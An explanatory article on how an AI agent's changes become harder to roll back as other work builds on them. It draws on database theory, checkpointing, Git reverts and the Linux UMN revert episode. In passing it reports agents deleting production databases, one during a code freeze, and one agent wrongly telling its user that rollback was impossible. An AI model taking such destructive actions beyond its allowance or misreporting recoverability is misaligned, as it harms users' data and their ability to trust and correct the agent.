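# Why an AI agent's work becomes harder to undo as others build on it

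## What it means to undo an agent's work

An AI agent is an AI model with access to tools, such as a command line, a database or an email account, that let it act on other systems as well as produce text. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses much the same definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). In a general explanation of agents, Anthropic says they differ from chatbots by working in a loop. The agent plans a step, takes it, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs to check in with a person. When a step turns out to be a mistake, someone has to undo it. How hard that is depends on what the agent did and on what other people and programs have done since.

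Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) that Anthropic sampled, so merging code is a useful first example. Programmers keep a project's code in a shared repository, which records every change as a commit. An agent that has finished a piece of code opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add its commits to the shared version. Merging the pull request puts the change into the version everyone else works from. Similarly, when an agent adds, alters or deletes records in a database, any program that reads the database afterwards gets the changed data. A message passes information to a person or system that the agent does not control.

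All of these actions change the world state, which is everything outside the agent's own memory that its actions can change, such as files, records, accounts and other people's plans. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on how agents carry out tasks, distinguishes the world state from the agent's context, the text the model receives as input. Cutting the context back to an earlier point always removes what the agent has learned since then. The world state can be only partly rolled back, and how much depends on the action.

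### Why firms let agents act first

A person could approve each action in advance, and until August 2026 that was the default in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. But people do not read what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users accept 97% of permission prompts, although they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The company also hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the share was about 5% among those who had clicked through 50 or more prompts.

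Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, where they might have taken more care. Still, it is hard to dispute that confirmation fatigue exists. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that it is real, but notes that the automated check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

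Approval is even harder on longer tasks. In the autonomy study, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggested a likely reason is that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they still supervise by watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

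In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave the name "post-facto validation" to letting an agent act first and having a person check the outcome. They argue that people struggle to judge code by reading it and find it much easier to judge what the code did. Mistakes are handled with an undo function where one is feasible. Elsewhere, the possible damage is limited, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

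Speed is the commercial reason for letting agents merge work first and correct it later. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that spent five months building an internal product without any hand-written code. Three engineers, later seven, directed agents that opened and merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. The agents often merged their own work, and human review was optional. Single runs regularly lasted six hours or more, often while the engineers slept. Lopopolo writes that in such a setting "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive", but that the same practice would be irresponsible where throughput is low.

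That is one team's account of its own product, and most of the users were colleagues, so mistakes affected few people outside the company. Even there, the agents copied weak patterns from existing code. The engineers at first spent every Friday cleaning up, then set other agents to look for such patterns continually, to catch them within a day instead of letting them spread for days or weeks. Corrections took little effort partly because the team made them early. Patil and colleagues had already pointed out, as a design problem, that when feedback on an action arrives late, the system may have built further state on top of it.

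### The vocabulary of undoing

Rollback means returning a system, or part of it, to the state it was in before a given action. Someone who changes the settings on a phone and then switches them all back has performed a rollback.

In Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, a revert is a rollback that adds a new commit to cancel an earlier one and keeps the later commits. Arch Linux's *git-revert* manual page describes its usual purpose as reversing a single faulty commit, and lists other commands for discarding uncommitted work. Similarly, the editor of a shared document might delete a sentence that a colleague added on Monday while keeping what others wrote on Tuesday.

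A restore is a rollback of data that replaces the current data with an earlier copy. Someone who restores a phone from last night's backup loses this morning's photographs unless another copy exists.

Rolling forward means leaving the mistaken action in the history and correcting its effects with new work. For example, a school that has sent out timetables with the wrong room number will not get them all back, so it puts a sign on that room's door directing people to the right one.

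A compensating action is a new action meant to offset an earlier one that nobody can erase. For example, if a shop charges a customer twice, it can issue a refund, but the card statement will still show both charges and the refund. *Revisable by Design* and *POLAR* (2026), a paper on screening agents' tool calls for risk, both trace the idea to the "saga", a scheme for long database transactions that Garcia-Molina and Salem published in 1987. Some agent systems now prepare compensating actions when they plan a task and run them in reverse order if the task fails.

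Compensation is weaker than rollback. *Revisable by Design* calls an action reversible if it has an inverse, so that performing the action and then the inverse leaves everything as it was. An action is compensable if it has no inverse but some further action brings the world into an acceptable state, and irreversible if no compensation exists or if compensating would take too much money or effort. An acceptable state can still differ from the original one. For example, a refund returns a customer's money, but not the fee that the bank charged for an overdrawn account in the meantime.

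*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, uses "rollback" to cover three operations that the literature treats separately: correcting an agent's stored facts, backing out of a half-finished task, and undoing an action that has already affected the outside world, such as a payment. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer a mechanism for any of them.

### What stands in the way

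Some actions are irreversible from the start. If an agent posts a password on a public forum, deleting the post does not make its readers forget it. The owner can change the password, but that is rolling forward, not undoing the leak. *Remediation*, Vanlightly's essay on recovering from agents' errors, gives the example of an email sent to the wrong person, who cannot unread it. Bank transfers are close to irreversible, and so are other actions outside a company's "four walls of control", a phrase Devvret Rishi of the data-security company Rubrik used in an interview for IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*

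In other cases rollback fails because nobody kept the old state. Backups take up storage and providers delete them on a schedule. The cloud host Railway, for example, keeps monthly backups for three months, and a customer who wipes a storage volume deletes all of that volume's backups as well. Three widely reported deletions differ mainly on this point:

- In July 2025 an agent from the programming service Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, during a code freeze. It told him that rollback was impossible. As Vanlightly recounts, Lemkin tried anyway and got his data back, thanks to checkpoints, saved copies of state to which a user can return.
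- In April 2026 an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a customer of Railway, with a single command that Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reproduces in the provider's own account. The first word from Railway was that it could not recover the data. It then did so, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, and broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.
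- In October 2026 the makers of a Swedish television series lost a finished season weeks before its release and had to cut it again from the raw footage, because the backup system had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relays press sources who blame an AI agent. The broadcaster, TV4, blames "the human factor". For the question of recovery it makes no difference who is right.

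Better storage would have solved the Swedish case, but it does not help with the remaining obstacle: later work now depends on the agent's action. Even if the old state is safely backed up and the restore command works perfectly, the rollback still does damage.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration: someone recorded the prior state in full, the party doing the undoing has the authority to write it back without help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. They then tested cases that met all three requirements but in which a colleague had since worked on the same material. In one test, an agent edited a text file, a second writer changed a separate paragraph, and the researchers restored the saved copy of the whole file. This removed both writers' changes in all four versions of the test. In another, an agent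 created a database table and someone later added a row to it. Removing the table left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but also deleted the new row. Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a recovery test has to measure both whether the mistake is gone and whether legitimate later changes have survived. Their tests were small and used artificial files chosen to probe particular claims about recovery, so they show that an exact rollback can destroy good work but not how often it does.

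In its autonomy study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each tool call in isolation, because Anthropic could not reconstruct the sequences the calls belonged to. An action that was easy to undo when the agent took it, but became very hard to undo over the next week as others built on it, would therefore count as reversible.

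### A pricing change over ten days

For example, a company might have a pricing function, a short piece of code that other programs call to get the price of a product. For a product that costs $20, the function returns 20. An agent changes it to return 2000, the price in cents.

| Label | Day | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | The agent merges the change from dollars to cents. |
| B | 1 | A colleague writes an invoice module that treats the function's result as cents. |
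| C | 2 | A nightly job begins storing sales totals in cents. |
| D | 4 | A report built on those totals goes to a client, who places an order on the strength of it. |
| E | 5 | Someone changes a logo. |
| F | 6 | A second colleague fixes a bug in the invoice module. |

On day 10 someone finds that A was wrong and that the function should have gone on returning dollars.

On day 0, one revert would have undone A and put everything back in a few minutes, because nobody had used the new result yet.

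By day 3 the same revert would have caused new errors. The function would return 20 again, the invoice module would read that as 20 cents, and customers would be billed a hundredth of the price. The nightly job would start adding dollar amounts to a table that already held cents. Undoing A properly would have meant changing the invoice module and the nightly job at the same time and converting the stored totals. That is more work and involves more people, but the company could still do all of it.

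On day 10 there is over a week of stored totals to convert. The invoice module now contains F, a bug fix that the company wants to keep, so nobody can simply go back to an earlier version of the module. Returning the whole system to its state before A would remove the fix and also the new logo, which has nothing to do with prices. The client has a copy of the report and has placed an order, and no command inside the company can undo either, so somebody has to write to the client and explain. The agent's change is the same few characters of code that it was on day 0, but its dependency closure has grown, which is A together with all the work that depends on it directly or through other work.

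An automated check probably would not have stopped A in advance. Claude Code's check, for instance, targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and on day 0 the pricing change was none of these. A person who knew the pricing code might have caught it, but the agent would have had to wait for their review.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of where errors enter agents' work on long tasks, treats permission and reversibility as independent guarantees: enforcement constrains an action before it occurs, while rollback and compensation address its effects afterwards. A firm that lets its agents act without prior approval relies on rollback instead. Relying on rollback for the pricing change would have been reasonable on day 0, debatable on day 3 and a mistake by day 10. Whether rollback can replace approval depends on how quickly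 others build on an agent's work and how long its errors go unnoticed.

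## How later work comes to depend on an earlier action

The pricing change became hard to undo because other work used its result. Database researchers, designers of distributed systems and developers of version control tools all had to define this kind of dependence exactly, because their systems must cancel one piece of work without corrupting the rest. Their definitions differ. In database theory, one program depends on another if it read what the other wrote. In version control, dependence mostly means that two changes touch the same lines. The pricing change looks harmless by that definition, but it looks dangerous by the database one because other work read its result.

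### Reading from another transaction

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit, such as lowering one bank balance and raising another. If the program finishes normally, the transaction commits, and the database guarantees that the transaction's effects will last. (In Git, "commit" means a recorded change.) If something goes wrong before the commit, the transaction aborts, and the database removes everything the transaction wrote. A cash machine should therefore wait for the commit before it pays out.

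*Concurrency Control and Recovery in Database Systems*, a 1987 textbook by Bernstein, Hadzilacos and Goodman, defines dependence between transactions through the relation "reads from". Transaction T2 reads from T1 if T2 reads an item that T1 wrote, T1 has not aborted by then, and any transaction that wrote to the item in between has aborted. A commentary on the book, *Chapter 2* (2025), describes its treatment as foundational.

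Suppose an item x starts at 1. Transaction T1 sets x to 2, and transaction T2 reads the 2 and uses it to calculate a new value for y. If T1 then aborts, the database puts x back to 1. The new y was based on a value of x that has been undone, so the database has to abort T2 as well, which is called a cascading abort. *Schedule Properties*, a set of lecture notes from the University of New South Wales, shows that a cascade can reach transactions that share no data with the one that failed. If a third transaction, T3, had read the new y, the database would have to abort T3 too, although T3 never touched x.

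Course slides from the Technical University of Munich give a sequence that no database should allow: transaction T1 writes x, transaction T2 reads x, T2 commits, and T1 aborts. The database then has no correct option, because keeping T2 means keeping results that came from a cancelled value, and removing T2 breaks the guarantee the database gave when T2 committed. A cash machine may already have paid out money relying on that guarantee.

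Databases avoid this by controlling the order of commits. According to the TUM slides, a schedule (the order in which the operations of several transactions run) is recoverable if every transaction commits only after all the transactions it read from have committed. Recoverable schedules can still produce long cascades, so most databases let transactions read only committed values. This stricter rule reduces the number of transactions that can run at the same time, according to UNSW.

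All of these rules make dependents wait, and they only cover errors found before the commit. Suppose T1 and T2 have both committed, in the right order, and someone then discovers that T1 was wrong. The schedule was recoverable, but the database can't abort either transaction because it has guaranteed both results. It can only run a new transaction that corrects them.

An agent's merge is much like a database commit, because everyone else can use the change immediately. In the pricing example, the error was discovered on day 10, long after the invoice module and the nightly job had "committed" too. If the database rule were applied strictly, nobody would use an agent's code until someone had confirmed that it was correct, which would bring back the approval step that firms wanted to drop.

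A correct undo produces the state that would exist now if the mistake had never happened. This is the same as the state before the mistake only if nobody has written anything since. Suppose x starts at 1, T1 sets it to 2, T2 sets it to 3 without reading it, and T1 then aborts. Undoing T1 by putting back the 1 would destroy T2's work. x should stay at 3, because that is what it would be if T1 had never run. Waghmare and Sufi's test with the text file failed because the saved copy perfectly recorded the earlier state, which was the wrong one to go back to.

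### The domino effect

Programs on separate computers often share no database and influence each other by sending messages. If one crashes, it can restart from a checkpoint, but the others may have received messages that it sent after saving that checkpoint. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues call a set of states consistent if every message shown as received in one program's state is shown as sent in the sender's state. So if the sender goes back to a state from before it sent a message, the receiver must go back to a state from before the message arrived.

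When programs each choose when to save checkpoints, they can lose all their work. The survey calls this the domino effect and traces it to Randell's *System structure for software fault tolerance* (1975). It can happen with only two programs. In the following example, P and Q each save their state at the start, and every message arrives immediately.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | P sends message 1 to Q. |
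| 2 | Q saves a checkpoint. |
| 3 | Q sends message 2 to P. |
| 4 | P saves a checkpoint. |
| 5 | P sends message 3 to Q. |
| 6 | Q saves a checkpoint. |
| 7 | Q sends message 4 to P. |
| 8 | Q crashes. |

Q has a checkpoint from just before the crash, so it looks as if very little is lost. The recovery goes as follows:

1. Q restarts from step 6, before it sent message 4. P has already received message 4, so P must go back to its checkpoint at step 4.
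2. At step 4, P had not yet sent message 3. Q's checkpoint from step 6 includes message 3, so Q must go back to step 2.
3. At step 2, Q had not yet sent message 2. P's checkpoint from step 4 includes message 2, so P must go back to the start.
4. At the start, P had not sent message 1. Q's checkpoint from step 2 includes it, so Q must go back to the start as well.

Every checkpoint was intact, but none of those saved along the way was usable. Velardi (1983) describes the same alternation, in which restoring one program to an earlier state forces the other further back. Two agents that exchange work and save checkpoints independently are in the same position as P and Q.

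The usual remedy is for programs to coordinate their checkpoints so that a rollback can always stop at a recent consistent set. In *Checkpointing and Error Recovery in Distributed Systems*, McDermid (1980) rejected halting a whole system to copy it all at once. He judged this infeasible, partly because a real-time system may be unable to pause. He instead had each component save its state at every interaction, and accepted that this might store more than recovery needs.

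Another remedy is to log the messages and replay them after a crash. Elnozahy and colleagues report that systems with such logs generally escape the domino effect. But they assume that a failed program stops, and that everything it sent before stopping was correct. If an agent has sent a wrong price, the replay will send the same wrong price. Logging therefore protects against crashes but does little about mistakes an agent makes while running normally.

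### Changes that commute

In version control, the unit of work is the patch, a record of the differences between two versions of a file. *A Categorical Theory of Patches* (Mimram and Di Giusto, 2013) models a file as a sequence of lines and a patch as a set of insertions and deletions. In one example, two people start from a file with the lines *a b*. One changes it to *a c c b* and the other to *a b c d*. The merged file should be *a c c b c d*, whichever patch comes first.

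To combine the patches, the tool has to adjust whichever one it applies second. The lines *c d* originally belonged after line 2 and now belong after line 4. Mimram and Di Giusto call the adjusted patch a residual, and require it to have the same effect as the original once the other patch is in place. Sometimes no suitable result exists. If one person turns *a b* into *a c b* and the other turns it into *a d b*, nothing determines whether *c* or *d* should come first, so the patches conflict and a person has to choose.

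Two changes commute if applying them in either order gives the same result. This provides a test for whether someone can remove a change from the middle of a history. Suppose the history is A followed by E, and someone adds A⁻¹, the inverse of A, at the end:

A, E, A⁻¹

If A⁻¹ and E commute, they can swap places:

A, A⁻¹, E

A and A⁻¹ are now adjacent, so they cancel and leave only E, as if A had never happened. With more changes in between, the inverse has to move past each of them, and it can't move past one that doesn't commute with it. Mimram and Di Giusto note that developers of Darcs, a version control system, have worked on a theory of patches along these lines. Git's revert works differently but has the same problem when later changes overlap with the one being reverted.

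Whether two changes commute depends partly on how the system records them. Suppose an account holds $100, an agent wrongly adds $5, and the customer then deposits $10. If the system recorded the agent's action as "add 5", the inverse is "subtract 5", which commutes with the deposit and leaves the correct $110. If the system recorded it as "set the balance to 105", the inverse is "set the balance to 100", which erases the customer's deposit. In database theory, additions and subtractions on one item are compatible with each other, but overwriting the item conflicts with both. Reading the balance also conflicts with adding to it, because someone who read it between the two changes saw $105 and may have acted on it.

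A more serious limitation of patches for undoing an agent's work is that they describe only text. In the pricing example, the agent changed the pricing function (A), and a colleague later wrote an invoice module (B) in a different file. As text, A and B commute, so a tool that compares lines would remove A without reporting a conflict, and the invoices would be wrong. The database relation catches the problem because the invoice module reads from the pricing function.

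### The closure of the pricing change

An arrow in the graph below means that the later work used the result of the earlier work.

```
A  cents change ---> B  invoice module ---> F  bug fix
       |
       +-----------> C  nightly totals ---> D  client's report and order

E  new logo
```

To compute the dependency closure of A, start with A and keep adding dependents until there are none left to add:

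- A on its own gives {A}.
- B and C both use the pricing function, which gives {A, B, C}.
- D uses the totals from C, and F changes the module that B created, which gives {A, B, C, D, F}.
- Nothing further depends on D or F, so the calculation stops.

E does not depend on A, because the logo would look the same whether or not anyone had changed the pricing function. E therefore commutes with A and can stay if A is undone.

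McDermid describes a protocol that does much the same calculation automatically. When a component finds that one of its steps was faulty, "fail messages" travel along the recorded dependencies. Every step that used a faulty result becomes dead and passes the message on. He calls the dead part of the graph the "work lost". This loss is acceptable in his setting because the programs can restart from the surviving checkpoints and redo the work.

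Both rollbacks available to the company are bad. Undoing A alone breaks the invoice module. Undoing everything in the closure that the company controls would leave a consistent system, since no remaining code would require amounts in cents, but it would also delete a working invoice module, a bug fix and more than a week of sales totals.

Nearly all of that is good work. The colleague who wrote B read the function's output correctly. Without A, the colleague would presumably still have written an invoice module, but one that reads dollars. A correct undo should aim for that state, but no backup contains it because nobody has written that version of the module. Someone has to write it now by changing how the existing module treats prices and keeping the bug fix. This is called rolling forward, and here it comes closer than any rollback to what would have happened without the error.

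The closure is still useful as a list of things for the company to inspect. It includes the invoice module, the totals and the report, but not the logo.

### Missing and false dependencies

The graph so far has been complete and correct because the example is invented. A real company would have to build its graph from records, which leave out some dependencies and include others that do not matter.

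The theories avoid the problem of missing dependencies by assuming that programs can affect each other only in ways the system can record. In database theory, transactions affect each other only through data in the database. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that programs communicate only through messages. The system McDermid worked with enforced this by prohibiting shared data areas, so programs had no unrecorded way to influence one another.

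An office is different because people read things and act on them. Suppose that on day 3 a manager reads the nightly totals, mistakes cents for dollars, concludes that sales have soared and orders extra stock. The order depends on A just as the invoice module does. But the manager typed it into another system by hand, so no software connects the two, and a closure computed from the company's records would leave the order out. The company could repair everything on its list and still receive stock it cannot sell. The same can happen within a database when a clerk reads a figure on the screen and types it into a second transaction, because the database has no record of where the figure came from.

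False dependencies arise when records show that one piece of work had contact with another but not whether it used it. Programmers often import a module, which makes its functions available to their code, and then never call them. A tool that builds the graph from import statements would list such a file as a dependent of A, even though the price format doesn't affect it. The message protocols have the same weakness. In the example with P and Q, P has to roll back after Q's crash even if message 4 was an automatic acknowledgement that P ignored.

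Later work can use an earlier result without depending on it. If the client's report had taken its figures from both the nightly totals and a separate set of accounts that agreed with them, the figures would still have a source without the totals. *Provenance Guided Rollback Suggestions* (Zhao, Subotić and colleagues, 2025) deals with programs that derive results from facts by explicit rules, where software can track whether a result has other support. Older methods for updating such results deleted too much when a fact was removed and then had to derive some of it again. Newer methods count the separate ways of deriving each result and delete it only when the count reaches zero.

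Zhao and colleagues use the recorded derivations to decide what to undo. In their main example, a programmer adds two lines to a program, and an automated analysis then warns that an ordinary user's session could give access to a secure one. Their tool traces how the analysis produced the warning and finds that only one of the lines contributed to it, so the programmer can remove that line and keep the other. The researchers observe that people usually roll back the whole update while looking for the cause. In tests on Java programs, the tool was more than 26.9 times faster overall than delta debugging, a general method that tries out subsets of the changes. It also found a smaller set of changes to undo in 27% of the benchmarks.

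These results are encouraging for analyses of that kind, where every conclusion follows from a written rule, but the user also has to tell the tool which results are wrong. No comparable record exists of why a colleague designed a module a particular way or why a client placed an order.

If the graph is missing a dependency, faulty work can stay in place without any warning. The harm from a false dependency, such as an unused import, depends on how people use the graph. If they treat the closure as a list of things to check, someone wastes a few minutes, but if a tool automatically deletes everything in the closure, it deletes a file that had nothing wrong with it.

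## Reverting merged code after others have changed it

A dependency graph would show a company what to inspect before reverting a commit, but Git has no such graph. To revert a commit, Git compares three versions of the text and combines them. This makes most reverts quick, but it also means Git detects only some of the damage a revert can do.

### How Git reverts an old commit

Git combines people's edits with a three-way merge, which compares two later versions of a file with a base version, region by region. If only one version differs from the base in a region, Git uses that version. If both contain the same change, Git makes it once. If they change the same lines differently, Git stops and marks a conflict that a person has to resolve.

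A revert is a three-way merge with unusual inputs:

1. Git takes the unwanted commit as the base, meaning the code as it stood just after that commit.
2. One side of the merge is the commit's parent, the code as it stood just before. Going from the base to the parent is the unwanted change in reverse.
3. The other side is the present code. Going from the base to the present code covers everything that anyone has done since.
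4. Git merges the two sides, which should keep the later work and drop the unwanted change.
5. It saves the result as a new commit at the end of the history.

Git used to revert a commit by applying its patch backwards. In *Redo "revert" using three-way merge machinery*, Junio Hamano explains that he switched to a three-way merge because the old method was sometimes too rigid and failed, whereas programmers were already used to resolving merge conflicts by hand.

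Suppose the pricing function from the earlier example originally looked like this:

```
def price(product):
    check_product(product)
    amount = catalogue[product]
    return amount
```

The agent's commit changes the last line to `return amount * 100`. A colleague later adds a line near the top that logs each request, so the present code is:

```
def price(product):
    log_request(product)
    check_product(product)
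    amount = catalogue[product]
    return amount * 100
```

Near the top, only the present code differs from the base, so Git keeps the new logging line. On the last line, only the parent differs from the base, so Git restores `return amount`. The revert finishes with no conflicts to resolve.

Now suppose the colleague had added a discount to the last line instead:

| Version | Role in the merge | Last line |
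|---|---|---|
| Agent's commit | Base | `return amount * 100` |
| Its parent | One side | `return amount` |
| Present code | Other side | `return amount * 100 - discount(product)` |

The two sides differ from the base in different ways, so Git reports a conflict. The obvious resolution, `return amount - discount(product)`, is right only if the discount is in dollars. The colleague wrote it when prices were in cents, so it is probably in cents too, in which case a $1 discount would take $100 off the price. Whoever resolves the conflict has to know or find out which unit the discount uses.

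A revert can also be empty. If someone has already changed the last line back to `return amount`, the current code matches the parent, so Git has nothing to change.

If an agent has made several commits to the same lines, someone who wants to remove them all should revert the newest first, because each revert then applies to the text as its commit left it. Starting with the oldest is more likely to cause conflicts with the agent's later commits. Another option is to treat the whole series as one large commit and revert it in a single merge.

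### When a revert goes wrong

A conflict is the least harmful way for a revert to fail, because Git reports it immediately and the shared code stays unchanged until someone resolves it.

Sometimes a revert merges cleanly but breaks the code. Suppose the agent's commit had also added a function called `to_cents`, and the invoice module, in another file, now calls it. Reverting the commit deletes the function, and Git finds no overlap because nobody has edited the deleted lines. In C, the language of the Linux kernel, the build (the step that turns code into a working program) would then fail with an error naming the missing function. In Python, the language of the example, the error might not appear until the program tries to send an invoice. Either way, the cause is easy to find, and the repair may be as simple as restoring `to_cents`.

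In the worst case, the code builds but behaves wrongly, as it would have after a revert of the pricing change on day 3. A compiler could have caught that error if the programmers had declared dollars and cents as different types, but here both were plain numbers.

Tests might catch the mistake, depending on how the colleague wrote them. A test that calls the real pricing function and checks the final invoice would fail after the revert. But programmers often replace other parts of a system with fixed values so they can test one part on its own. A test that always gives the invoice module the number 2000 would still pass, and the company might first notice the mistake in its accounts.

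### Why a reverted branch is hard to merge again

Programmers often develop a feature on a branch, a separate line of commits, and join it to the main version when it is ready. The commit that joins them, called a merge commit, has two parents, one on the branch and one on the main version. Accepting a pull request often creates a merge commit, so undoing an agent's pull request can mean reverting one.

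Git can't tell which of the two parents it should go back to. According to Git's own manual page for the revert command, the user has to specify which one counts as the mainline. Git then removes everything the branch brought in. The difficulty comes later, when someone has corrected the branch and wants to merge it again:

```
main     o---o---M---o---W---o---N
                /               /
branch   1-----2-------3-------4
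```

Here M merges commits 1 and 2 into the main version, and W reverts M. Commits 3 and 4 correct the mistakes, and N merges the branch again. After N, the main version contains only the changes from 3 and 4, although one would expect it to contain all four. Git's how-to guide *revert a faulty merge* explains this with a similar diagram.

This happens because Git uses the latest commit that both lines share as the base for a merge. M has already joined the two lines, so that base is commit 2. Since then, the branch has gained only commits 3 and 4, and W has removed the changes in commits 1 and 2 from the main version. Git combines both sets of changes, so it keeps the removal and adds commits 3 and 4.

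If the corrections touch lines that W deleted, Git reports a conflict and someone will probably work out what happened. If they are elsewhere, the merge succeeds, and the main version ends up with corrections to a feature it no longer has.

W changed the files but not the record that M had merged the branch. The manual therefore warns that reverting a merge amounts to declaring that you will never want its changes. The usual remedy is to revert W before merging again, which brings 1 and 2 back. Yorav-Raphael (2024), in *Regarding howto/revert-a-faulty-merge.txt*, complains that this simple step is hard to remember. He suggests undoing the changes on the branch, merging the undo into the main version, and then reversing the undo on the branch. The next ordinary merge would bring everything back.

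Agents often pick up work that they or other agents started. An agent that sees only the branch would have no reason to suspect that W exists.

### The University of Minnesota patches

In April 2021 the developers of the Linux kernel tried to remove everything one group had contributed. The kernel is the part of the operating system that manages memory and hardware. Anyone can send a patch, and the maintainer responsible for that part of the code decides whether to accept it.

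Mason, Rostedt and colleagues (2021) recount the incident in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, written on behalf of the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board. Researchers at the university began sending bug fixes in 2018 and contributed about 400 over two years, mostly related to particular research papers. In August 2020, some of them also sent patches under false names to test whether reviewers would catch deliberate flaws. The experiment became public that November. In April 2021, after months of silence, the university's developers sent a new batch of poor patches, and many people in the kernel community suspected another trick.

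Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer, asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university. The next day, in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits* (Kroah-Hartman, 2021), he proposed removing all its earlier patches until someone had reviewed them again. He attached 190 reverts that he called "easy". The other 68 commits, 26% of the total, could not simply be reverted, so he left them for manual review. In some cases this was because other developers had already reverted the commit or repaired it with later patches.

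Kroah-Hartman took these earlier repairs as proof that the university's submissions were "almost universally wrong". The later review found the opposite.

The 190 reverts were easy in that Git could apply them, but they were not necessarily right. By the end of the first day, developers had asked him to drop 24 of them, according to a count by Mukherjee (2021), in *[resend] revert series of umn.edu commits for v5.11.y*.

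One of the disputed reverts concerned the driver for an old type of network card. The driver calls the kernel to map the card's memory to an address, then writes to that address. The university's patch had added a check that stops the driver if the mapping fails. Kroah-Hartman wanted to remove the check because the new code failed to release some memory when it stopped the driver. He also thought the mapping could never fail on such a card.

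Russell King (2021), in *[PATCH 131/190] Revert "net: 8390: fix potential NULL pointer dereferences"*, went through the driver and disagreed. He found that the driver's general clean-up routine would release the memory later, and that the same temporary leak already existed elsewhere in the driver. Without the check, a failed mapping would crash the kernel. The revert only deleted ten lines that nothing else seems to have referred to, so Git and the compiler would not have flagged the problem, and finding it took someone who understood the driver.

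King also criticised how Kroah-Hartman was working. Every revert had the same standard explanation, and King thought Kroah-Hartman was rushing because he was swamped. King asked whether the clean-up itself was doing harm.

In practice, the plan to revert first and review later did not last. Ts'o (2021), in a reply under *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, explained that the reverts were going through normal review and would wait for the next development cycle. That left time to drop the ones that turned out to be mistaken. The advisory board and other developers re-reviewed 435 commits in total, including some that the university's researchers had sent from other email addresses:

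| Finding | Commits |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| In need of a revert and a proper fix | 39 |
| Already reverted or fixed by other developers | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the code they changed is gone | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

So 80% of the commits were correct. The 25 that other developers had already fixed or reverted had been wrong, but Mason and colleagues decided that nobody needed to remove them because the code was now right. When the repair was a fix rather than a revert, this is rolling forward. The fix depends on the faulty commit, just as the bug fix in the invoice module depends on the module. Removing the faulty commit would cause a conflict or leave a correction to code that no longer exists.

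Even for the commits that had to be removed, a revert was seldom enough. Kroah-Hartman's last set of changes, *[PATCH 00/69] "Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review* (2021), contained 38 reverts, and 31 of them (82%) were each paired with a new fix. Most of the faulty patches were bad attempts to fix a bug, so removing one could bring the bug back. He dropped some of the changes at other developers' request, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University* reported that 37 reverts went in, about a month after his first email.

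In his message to Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for helping with what he called a "mess", as Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'*.

Older versions of Linux added to the work. Many users stay on an older version that still receives important fixes, so some of the university's patches existed in several copies. Mukherjee prepared separate sets of reverts for seven older versions, leaving out the 24 that people had objected to. Sasha Levin, another kernel developer, asked to wait until the matter was settled in the main version, so that the versions would not diverge. Kroah-Hartman agreed, and a month later he told Mukherjee that the seven sets were no longer needed because the "real" reverts and fixes were in the main version. If developers had applied the first set of reverts to the older versions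 straight away, they would have had to undo many of those too.

### Withdrawing everything from one contributor

A company could face a similar situation with an agent. If it discovered that one version of the agent had made a certain kind of mistake for months, or that an attacker had been feeding the agent instructions, the company might want to remove everything that version wrote.

There is a reasonable argument for reverting immediately. In the comments under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one reader argued that a project's main duty is to its users, so it should revert anything suspicious until someone has cleared it. Kroah-Hartman gave much the same reason at the start. If a contributor is hostile, one hidden back door could do more damage than losing several hundred small fixes.

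But that protection would have required the kernel developers to remove about nine correct commits for every one that needed to go, and many of the correct ones prevented crashes or memory leaks. One of the 190 reverts would have removed a patch meant to harden a function against malicious users. A mass revert is itself a large change that nobody has reviewed, so it is not obviously the safe choice.

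The reverts also targeted the wrong commits. The researchers had sent the test patches from Gmail accounts under invented names, so a search for the university's addresses would not have found them. In a mailing list message that Ts'o quotes, Doug Ledford made this point and called the 190 patches "collateral damage". Reviewers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch from the experiment. The one patch they accepted was valid, because its author had misunderstood how the driver worked and failed to introduce a flaw.

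Finding an agent's commits could be just as difficult. If agents commit under the names of the people who run them, a search by author will also return those people's own work. If a person copies an agent's code into their own commit, the search will miss it. A company that wants to keep this option has to record, when it merges each change, which agent wrote it and which version of that agent.

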